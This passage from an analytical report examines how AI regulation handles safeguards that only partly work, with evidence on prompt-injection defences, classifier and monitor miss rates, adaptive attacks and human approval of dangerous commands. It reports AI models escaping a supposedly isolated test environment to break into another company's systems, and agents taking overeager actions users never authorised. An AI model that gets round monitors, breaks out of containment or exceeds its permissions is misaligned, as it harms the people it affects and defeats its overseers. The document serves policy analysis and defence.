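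Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or adequate technical information. A provider would have a weak case for excluding prompt injection just because nobody can eliminate it, since the article also covers risks that can be reasonably mitigated. For example, the maker of the CV tool could stop it from rejecting or approving anyone without a recruiter's decision, and could tell employers which file formats can hide text.

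Providers must also test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. This prevents them from running the tests first and then deciding that the resulting miss rate is good enough. The Act lets providers choose the thresholds, as long as they are appropriate for the system's purpose.

Article 13 lists what the instructions for deployers must contain. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, the list includes:

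- the system's limitations, and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and deployers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels
- known or foreseeable circumstances of use or misuse that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures that let people oversee the system

For the CV tool, this would produce something close to a rate with the conditions it applies to. The employer might read that the tool followed 2% of the hidden instructions in a test set, and that the figure is worse for scanned documents (the numbers here are invented). But the wording suits ordinary errors better than attacks. A level of accuracy "which can be expected" makes sense to declare if the tool sometimes misreads a blurred scan, because how blurred scans are doesn't depend on how the tool performs. If applicants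 share a trick that works, however, the expected level will be wrong.

Article 13 does not specifically require providers to state a maximum harm. It also has no equivalent of the Medical Device Regulation's separate requirement that manufacturers inform users of any residual risks. A careful provider could state a limit under "limitations" or "human oversight measures", but a deployer who found none could not tell whether the provider had no limit or had left it out.

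The Act relies heavily on human oversight to address remaining risks. Article 14 says that oversight should prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A recruiter who does both still can't see instructions hidden in a CV as white text on a white page.

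### Dates, missing standards and one new ban

These duties do not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore buy a CV tool in November 2027 and use it for years without receiving the instructions Article 13 describes.

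One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including those that could require a provider to state a limit, were still in development.

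One rule about incomplete mitigations, added by the Omnibus, has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and also systems for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

A recital, which explains the ban but is not itself a rule, accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must also respond when people get around the safeguards. EU legislators have thus accepted controls that only reduce the rate of a very serious harm, probably because the provider of an image generator has no equivalent of a payment cap. The recital does not specify what rate would be sufficient or call for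 the provider to disclose the rate it achieves.

### What model developers tell the AI Office

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. One chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

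A developer that has signed this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The report must describe all safety mitigations and "their limitations". The code's example of a limitation is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

The AI Office would learn more from two other parts of the report than from a list of limitations. The developer must compare the risk when its mitigations are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. A large gap would show that safety depends heavily on mitigations that someone might bypass. The developer must also explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the report.

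Under the code, a developer that judges a risk acceptable must include a safety margin that accounts for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A medical-device maker that cannot estimate how often a protection will fail can assume that it always fails. The code is more lenient because it lets the developer choose the margin. The developer can also express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate", so a report could meet the code without giving any failure rates.

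The code is more exact about attackers who want to steal the model than about those who want to misuse it. The developer must name the kinds of thief that its security should withstand, as in a Common Criteria evaluation, but safety mitigations only have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code's single list of example safety mitigations includes filters, training a model to refuse, access for vetted users only, and techniques that give quantitative guarantees.

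On the question of who gets to read what, the code resembles the tiered arrangement that people worried about attackers might choose:

- The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.
- Companies that build on the model can ask for what they need to understand its "capabilities and limitations". The developer normally has 14 days to answer, but may protect trade secrets. This is in the transparency chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition.
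- The public gets summaries of the developer's safety framework and model reports, "as necessary".

The firm that builds the payment agent could use the second right to ask how often the underlying model obeys instructions hidden in emails. The firm's customers have no such right, because the duty is owed only to companies that integrate the model into their own systems.

If outside evaluators find a weakness, the code normally lets the developer delay their publication by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. After a serious incident, the developer must report any mitigation that failed or that someone got around. A stolen invoice payment would rarely count as a serious incident, and the code as a whole concerns much larger harms.

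Signing the code does not bring the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Known vulnerabilities that have no patch

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It is stricter than the AI rules in one respect, because manufacturers must put their products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The maker of an ordinary program can comply by fixing the flaws it knows about before release. But the provider of the payment agent knows that some hostile emails will get past the filter, and it cannot fix this. If the rule covers that weakness, a literal reading would bar the agent from the market permanently.

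The Act leaves some room for interpretation. Manufacturers apply its requirements based on their own risk assessment, and a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. If the agent could only draft payments for a person to send, the provider could plausibly argue that an injected instruction achieves little. That argument is harder to make with the $2,000 cap, since a fraudster who steals $2,000 has used the weakness effectively.

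A provider could also claim that prompt injection is a property of all language models and not a vulnerability in its own product. That would solve the provider's problem, but it would excuse an agent with no cap as readily as one with a cap. A better reading would treat the weakness as exploitable for any harm that no boundary limits. This would give the provider a reason to add boundaries and state them. The literal reading counts only known weaknesses, so it gives the provider a reason not to look for them.

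Two lesser-known requirements in the same Act fit AI better. Manufacturers must design products to reduce the impact of security incidents, and must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Setting a cap and disclosing it would serve both requirements.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. This reporting rule is also designed for flaws that someone finds once and then fixes. A provider whose filter regularly misses hostile emails might have to report every week, unless the authorities agree to treat all the misses as one vulnerability.

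### American rules and their redactions

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations document the risks that remain for companies that acquire their AI systems and for end users. NIST defines these residual risks as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so a provider might count prompt injection as mitigated once it has added a filter, and omit the attacks that still get through. An organisation could also document a risk without telling the people who bear it.

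California's SB 53 law applies to developers of the most capable models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover the payment agent's losses.

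A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises favours vaguer frameworks unless it also sets a minimum level of detail for mitigations. It would be easy to prove that a developer had broken a promise to keep successful attacks on its safeguards below 1%, but hard to prove that it had broken a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The description gives readers some idea of what is missing, but the law does not require developers to routinely show the full version to anyone who could judge whether a redaction protects the public or only the company. Under the EU code, by contrast, the AI Office has the full report from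 the start.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let developers publish a redacted safety plan and let the state's attorney general request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### Guides that sort controls by their effect

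GovTech's guidance on agents separates controls that limit impact from those that lower likelihood. GovTech recommends controls for each of the 46 risks in its register and gives each control one of three levels of importance. Teams cannot waive controls at the top level, which GovTech calls "cardinal".

The guidance shows how this works for prompt injection through malicious websites. It recommends three controls:

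1. Get search results through a structured interface instead of scraping web pages (cardinal).
2. Use a filter to detect injected instructions (cardinal).
3. Prefer results from verified, high-quality sites (standard).

All three controls make it less likely that the agent will meet or follow a hostile instruction, but none limits what the agent can do once an attacker has hijacked it. A team could adopt all of them and still have no boundary. Sorting controls by effect does not help much unless the guide also requires, for each serious risk, at least one control that limits impact.

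The paper behind the framework, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), does describe such controls. Khoo, Foo and Lee note that access controls contain the damage even when an attacker has compromised an agent. They assume that agents handling business transactions act "within authorized limits". They also expect significant residual risk after several controls are in place, because the field is changing quickly.

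GovTech's register can also list a risk that has no control. If nobody knows an effective one, the entry stays blank, and the development team has to decide whether it can accept the risk. But the register is for an organisation's own risk assessment, so customers may never see the blank entry.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, made a similar distinction in its 2025 list for language-model applications. One entry covers "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP first recommends ways to prevent this, such as removing unnecessary tools and requiring a person's approval. It then lists measures that will not prevent it but can limit the damage, such as logging and limiting how many actions the model can take in a given time.

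OWASP's division between preventive measures and measures that limit damage is close to the distinction between rate-reducing and bounding controls, but the two don't match exactly. OWASP lists removing a tool that sends money as preventive, even though it puts a firm limit on theft. Logging is listed as a way to limit damage, but it can't stop any damage that happens before someone reads the log.

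### What companies disclose in practice

Companies disclose less than these guides recommend. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by academic researchers, found that 25 had no published internal safety test results. The 2025 edition of the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major model developers an average score of about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, though the researchers had revised the criteria.

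To assess what companies promise about their mitigations, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

The frameworks were especially weak on risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept. To be useful, a tolerance needs both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's framework counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give the probability of such harm at which OpenAI would hold back a model. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds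 of misuse. No company combined a severity with a probability, and all 12 scored below 25% on risk tolerance.

Without a risk tolerance, nobody can work out how effective a mitigation has to be. Staff on a US weapons programme can determine how serious a risk is by looking up the hazard's severity and likelihood in a table. The companies' definitions would give the severity but not the likelihood.

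Several frameworks also made the required level of protection depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. A customer reading about Anthropic's safeguards would need to know that they might change in response to another company's release.

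The frameworks were more specific about protecting models from theft than about preventing misuse. Amazon spent nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and named encryption standards, which earned it a score of 74%. No company scored above 40% for its measures against misuse. This may be partly because companies can cite established standards for encryption, but no equivalent exists for filters or for training a model to refuse.

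No company showed that its measures against misuse were good enough to meet its own goals. The best scored 25%, mostly for plans to stress-test those measures or re-evaluate models with them in place. The companies also rarely acknowledged the assumptions behind their protections. Only Google DeepMind explicitly noted that measures to keep control of a model that might act against its developer's wishes depend on assumptions, and it did not state the assumptions for each measure.

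Stelling and colleagues scored only published documents, so a company with strict internal thresholds that it does not publish would score badly. They also used their own judgement for each of the 780 scores. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score so that others could challenge it. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

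No framework set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules).

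## Whether measured rates and claimed limits hold up against attackers

A threshold such as 1% helps only if someone can measure the rate and the measurement still holds after attackers have studied the defence. A limit such as the $2,000 cap does not depend on a rate, but it fails if one of its assumptions is false. Researchers and AI companies have tested both, mostly on agents that write programs or use office software.

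### One product's published error rates

Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of them. In its newer "auto mode", a classifier (a language model that allows or blocks actions) decides instead. A separate check looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would use auto mode from 14 August.

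Auto mode is a rate-reducing control, and Anthropic has published several figures for how often it fails.

| Test cases | Who chose them | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Anthropic, from employees' sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | Apollo Research | 7% |
| 720 prompt injection attempts | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | 0% |

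The first two figures come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An overeager action is one the agent takes to be helpful but the user did not authorise. For example, an agent asked to clean up old versions of some code might also delete the copies on a shared server. No attacker is involved, so the 17% is not an attack success rate.

The measured miss rate is also imprecise. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

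The 5.7% figure has a much narrower interval, roughly 4% to 7%, because the sample is larger. But Anthropic generated those leaks for the test, so they are less realistic than the cases behind the other figure.

The 17% miss rate resulted partly from Anthropic's choice to block fewer ordinary actions. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A provider could advertise a very low miss rate by blocking nearly everything, so a standard that requires providers to disclose either rate should require both.

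Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number" and says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic does not offer it as a replacement for careful review of critical systems. This advice works as a condition of use and is more informative to a deployer than the percentage.

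The Apollo figure shows how quickly a rate can go out of date. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it, partly with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A deployer who had tested the old version on its own worst cases would need to test them again.

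### What no failures in 720 attempts can prove

The last row of the table comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent comes across injected instructions, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n of them is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

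p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%.

However, the ten runs of each scenario may not be independent. If a model that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the repeats add no information and the test has only 72 separate results. The limit then rises to about 4%, which allows about 41 successes per 1,000 new attacks of the same kind, compared with about 4 under the first limit.

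Successful attacks can be independent across attempts or concentrated in particular tasks, and small open models have shown both patterns. Aljumaily and colleagues found that repeated attempts on a model with 1.5 billion parameters were close to independent. On a model with 7 billion, attacks got past the strictest check in only one of 13 tasks, but they did so in all 12 runs of that task. If no attack succeeds in a test, the provider can't tell which pattern applies. To claim a success rate below 0.1% under either pattern, it would need to test about 3,000 different scenarios.

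Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the set. The testers had tuned these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. Across three models, that would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test could therefore show very little about how much protection auto mode itself adds.

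Anthropic published more informative results about a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when that model had full access, and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the second figure may already have changed.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a security researcher's targeted attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told the researcher that the product was "working as designed".

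The 0% and the 80% are compatible because the 0% is an average over 72 scenarios that the testers had prepared against another model, while the 80% is the success rate of a single attack built for this product. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a provider that discloses an average should also disclose the success rate of the best known attack.

Anthropic's reply is consistent with its announcement, where it warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because the mode relies on classification. The reply also resembles Microsoft's policy on defence-in-depth features, except that Microsoft lists those features before anyone reports a bypass.

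### How rates grow with repeated attempts

The Anthropic model whose figures rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Narisetty and colleagues also quote its result for ten attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

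Assuming that attempts are independent gives a fairly accurate prediction for ten attempts but one that is far too high for a hundred, possibly because some test cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed on 37% of the cases, and that each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts would then be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to what the testers measured. Other mixtures of hard and easy cases might fit just as well.

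If something like this is true, the average hides how risk varies by task, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Repeated attempts pose little risk to a company whose use of the model resembles the resistant cases, but other companies should expect an attacker who tries a hundred times to almost always succeed at least once. A provider could help by publishing the rate for each kind of task.

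Attack success rates for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model) gives a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, but an attacker with that many attempts was still more likely than not to succeed.

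Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Its summary also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Comparing a model with the previous one helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a customer deciding how much money an agent should have access to needs the attack success rates at several numbers of attempts.

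### When the attacker has studied the defence

Many published defences report good results because they were tested against attacks that existed before the defence did. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human testers reached a 100% success rate.

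One of the twelve was Spotlighting, which marks outside text and is one of the defences Microsoft classes as probabilistic. Its developers had reported that it cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from above 50% to below 2%. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 95%. Both measurements can be correct, but a customer who saw only the first would badly misjudge the product.

The choice of statistic can also mislead. The detector Attention Tracker scored perfectly on standard benchmarks when measured by how well it ranked attacks above harmless text. On another benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and a simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

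Short tests have a similar weakness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from the replies. Each defence first faced 25 rounds of ten attacks. One of the most durable defences repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions. It leaked in 0.4% of these attacks, and never more than a trivial fragment.

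The researchers then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. That defence failed in round 277, after almost 2,800 attacks. The four other defences that the researchers tested singly, without a filter on the model's replies, had failed by then, one of them in round 39. The defences leaked almost nothing for long stretches, then suddenly leaked a lot. All five had begun to leak within the first 25 rounds, but a provider that stopped testing there could still have greatly overestimated how well they would hold up.

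With all the defences except the filter on replies combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret. The filter was the only defence that never leaked, and it was tested with 15,000 attacks. It is ordinary code that withholds any reply containing text from the standing instructions. By the formula for zero failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.02%.

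That number is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the program that counted the leaks both searched for exact matches. If the model had disclosed a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which a larger sample would not have fixed but a different way of recognising leaks might have. They also recommend testing with tools from Swept AI, the company where most of them work.

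Despite these results, rates can still show whether a new version is better than the last and help a deployer estimate the losses to expect behind a cap. But a rate measured in a test may be too high or too low for real use. Anthropic warns that auto mode's 7% miss rate does not describe real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses and most users will never face anything like them. For a user targeted by a capable attacker, 7% may be far too low. A provider should therefore state whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how long they kept trying.

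### Testing a limit

A control's name does not show whether it is a bounding control. Auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside site. But the classifier must recognise that an action is forbidden, and if it can fail to do so, a hard deny is still a rate-reducing control.

Progent is closer to a real limit. It checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them during a task. Progent's developers had tested it against adaptive attacks, and in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the tests with a weaker, openly available model, averaging the results over three runs.

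| Simulated setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up well, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The twelve defences in 2025 fared much worse. Progent's averages can mislead because they include the email and calendar setting, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. Across the other two settings, Progent cut the attack success rate from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% under the adaptive attack.

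Oddly, an attack designed to beat Progent did worse than one that was not. Narisetty and colleagues think the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one attack design on one small model, and they note that nobody has yet put defences of this kind through the broad, independent testing that defeated earlier ones. Their caution is more credible because their company builds products on the same approach.

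Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The completion rate was unchanged in the banking setting but fell by more than half in the Slack setting. CaMeL, the design that tracks where data came from, processes and produces almost three times as much text as an undefended agent.

A success rate is an awkward way to test a limit on harm. The 4.2% counts an attacker who sent one unwanted message the same as one who emptied an account. Evaluators should instead check whether any attack caused more harm than the provider said was possible.

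### Four checks on the same agent

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues came closer to such a test. They built an agent with 12 tools and 13 tasks, and compared four versions of a monitor that checks the agent's actions. The simplest checks only which tool the agent tries to use. The next two also check the details of the action, but only one of them protects against disguised values. The strictest allows only what the current task requires.

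The researchers ran each monitor's code against the 33 working attack variants. They also had two real models operate the agent, with 156 attack runs for each model and monitor.

| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive checks of details | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks of details | 6 | 9% | 22% |
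| Task requirements | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The naive and hardened monitors look equally good with the real models, but the 33 variants show that one has three times as many holes as the other. The attacks on the real models never varied in form, so they did not expose the extra holes. A provider that tested its limit only with a fixed set of attacks could honestly report a good result for a badly written monitor.

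Other results in the study come from simulations that assume an attacker completely controls the model and the model always obeys. With only filters and warnings in place, the simulated attacker always succeeded and caused the worst harm on the researchers' ten-point scale. With the strictest monitor, the attacker still achieved something unauthorised in 23.1% of runs, but never anything severe, and the average harm was 0.69 out of 10. Attacks still succeed but the damage stays small, as one would expect from a bounding control.

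The simulation also assumed that filters become weaker with every attempt, so a persistent attacker always gets through eventually. Results from real models contradicted this. Spotlighting combined with a detector stopped all 156 attacks on the larger model. For the smaller one, the researchers calculated that an attacker would have a 38% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

This is limited evidence in favour of filters. The real attacks were not adapted to the detector, unlike those of Nasr and colleagues. The 156 runs also covered only 13 tasks. If every run of a task gives the same result, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 21%.

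A limit also protects only against the actions its rules cover. In another simulation, the researchers randomly removed rules from the strictest monitor. With a fifth of the rules missing, the average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and with two fifths missing it reached 3.21. Adding human approval and tracking of untrusted data reduced the harm but did not make up for the missing rules. A policy for the payment agent might cap payments but not refunds. The provider's statement about payments would still be true, but an attacker could take the money as refunds.

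Good rules need not make an agent less useful. With the strictest monitor, the larger model completed 99% of its harmless tasks, the same as without a monitor. The smaller model completed more of them with the monitor than without it, apparently because the monitor blocked the model's own mistakes. But the researchers wrote both the tasks and the rules. A company whose staff make requests that nobody foresaw would probably see more legitimate work blocked, as happened with Progent.

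Some limits on an agent's actions do not stop information from leaking. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels that indirectly leak private data from their own system. A provider could truthfully claim that an agent like this cannot send a file to an unapproved address, but not that none of the file's contents will ever leak.

### An isolated environment that was not isolated

The most serious known failure of a claimed limit on AI models happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". The models could reach the network only through an internal service that fetched software packages for them to install.

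OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the environment, but the models found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used them to reach the internet.

The isolation was meant to be a boundary, but it depended on the package service withstanding whatever was inside. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, treats the incident as a failure of architecture and configuration. "No internet access, provided that the package service resists an attacker as capable as the model" would have been more useful than "highly isolated", because the testers would have known what to check each time they brought in a stronger model.

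The boundary failed more than once. During a training run in late May, an agent had already gained unauthorized internet access. Agents' activity then brought down the package service in early July. OpenAI finished rebuilding it on 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. One internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The total damage depended on how long the failure went unnoticed, as it would with a daily cap that nobody monitors.

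Rate-reducing controls might have helped. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It made both estimates afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Even so, they are a good argument against relying on a boundary alone, especially one that has not yet been tested against the model it is supposed to contain.

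OpenAI has since added network controls that are meant to hold even if an attacker takes over one service. This is a better kind of claim because it specifies a failure and what should still be true after it. An outside tester could check it by deliberately taking over a service.

### Harm that no permission rule can cap

In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, only one task got past the strictest monitor: a report on pressure readings. The agent had permission to write the report, and the injected text made it write a false one. The monitor could check whether the agent was allowed to write to that file but not whether the contents were true, so more permission checks would not have helped.

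The researchers gave this failure a low severity of 3 out of 10 because they score severity by the tool, regardless of the content. An operator who relied on the report to decide whether to shut down a pump might rate it much higher. If a provider measures harm this way, whether it can claim that no "severe" actions occurred depends partly on how it defined the term.

People may also be poor at catching false advice. Lorica describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could say they did not know. People with access to AI advice almost never did. They answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and they were nearly twice as confident.

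Lorica suggests several remedies, such as asking users for their own view before showing them the model's answer, and sending high-stakes decisions to someone more senior. These may make mistakes rarer, but they do not limit the harm one mistake can do. For false advice, a provider can therefore often state only a measured error rate, not a limit.

False advice can also defeat a limit that works perfectly. Suppose an injected instruction makes the payment agent tell a clerk that a fraudulent $88,000 invoice is genuine and urgent. The cap stops the agent from paying it, so the clerk logs in to the company's bank and pays it by hand.

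## Whether deployers act on what they are told

A disclosure reduces risk only if someone who receives it acts differently as a result. The clerk who paid the $88,000 invoice by hand may have done so despite knowing that the agent could be fooled. The provider could have written this in the manual, and the finance director could have passed it on.

A deployer has to read the disclosure, understand it, and change how it uses the system, for example by lowering a cap or blocking access to a folder. Completing one step doesn't guarantee the next. A finance director can understand that a filter misses some attacks and still give the agent access to every account.

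### Approving dangerous commands

Some of the most direct evidence on AI agents comes from programming agents that ask for permission before they run a command. The permission prompt discloses the exact command to the user just before it runs, when the user can still refuse it.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people use these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

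The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also reveal how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a provider should not count the two as independent layers of protection.

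Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit or fatigue would explain the drop, but testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working in their own code, and people might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. But they would have to catch over six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

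Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

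An AI standard could require proof that human approval works, just as medical-device rules require proof that instructions work. To get credit for having a person approve each payment, the payment agent's provider would have to plant some fraudulent payments and count how many the staff refused.

### Users who turn the checks off

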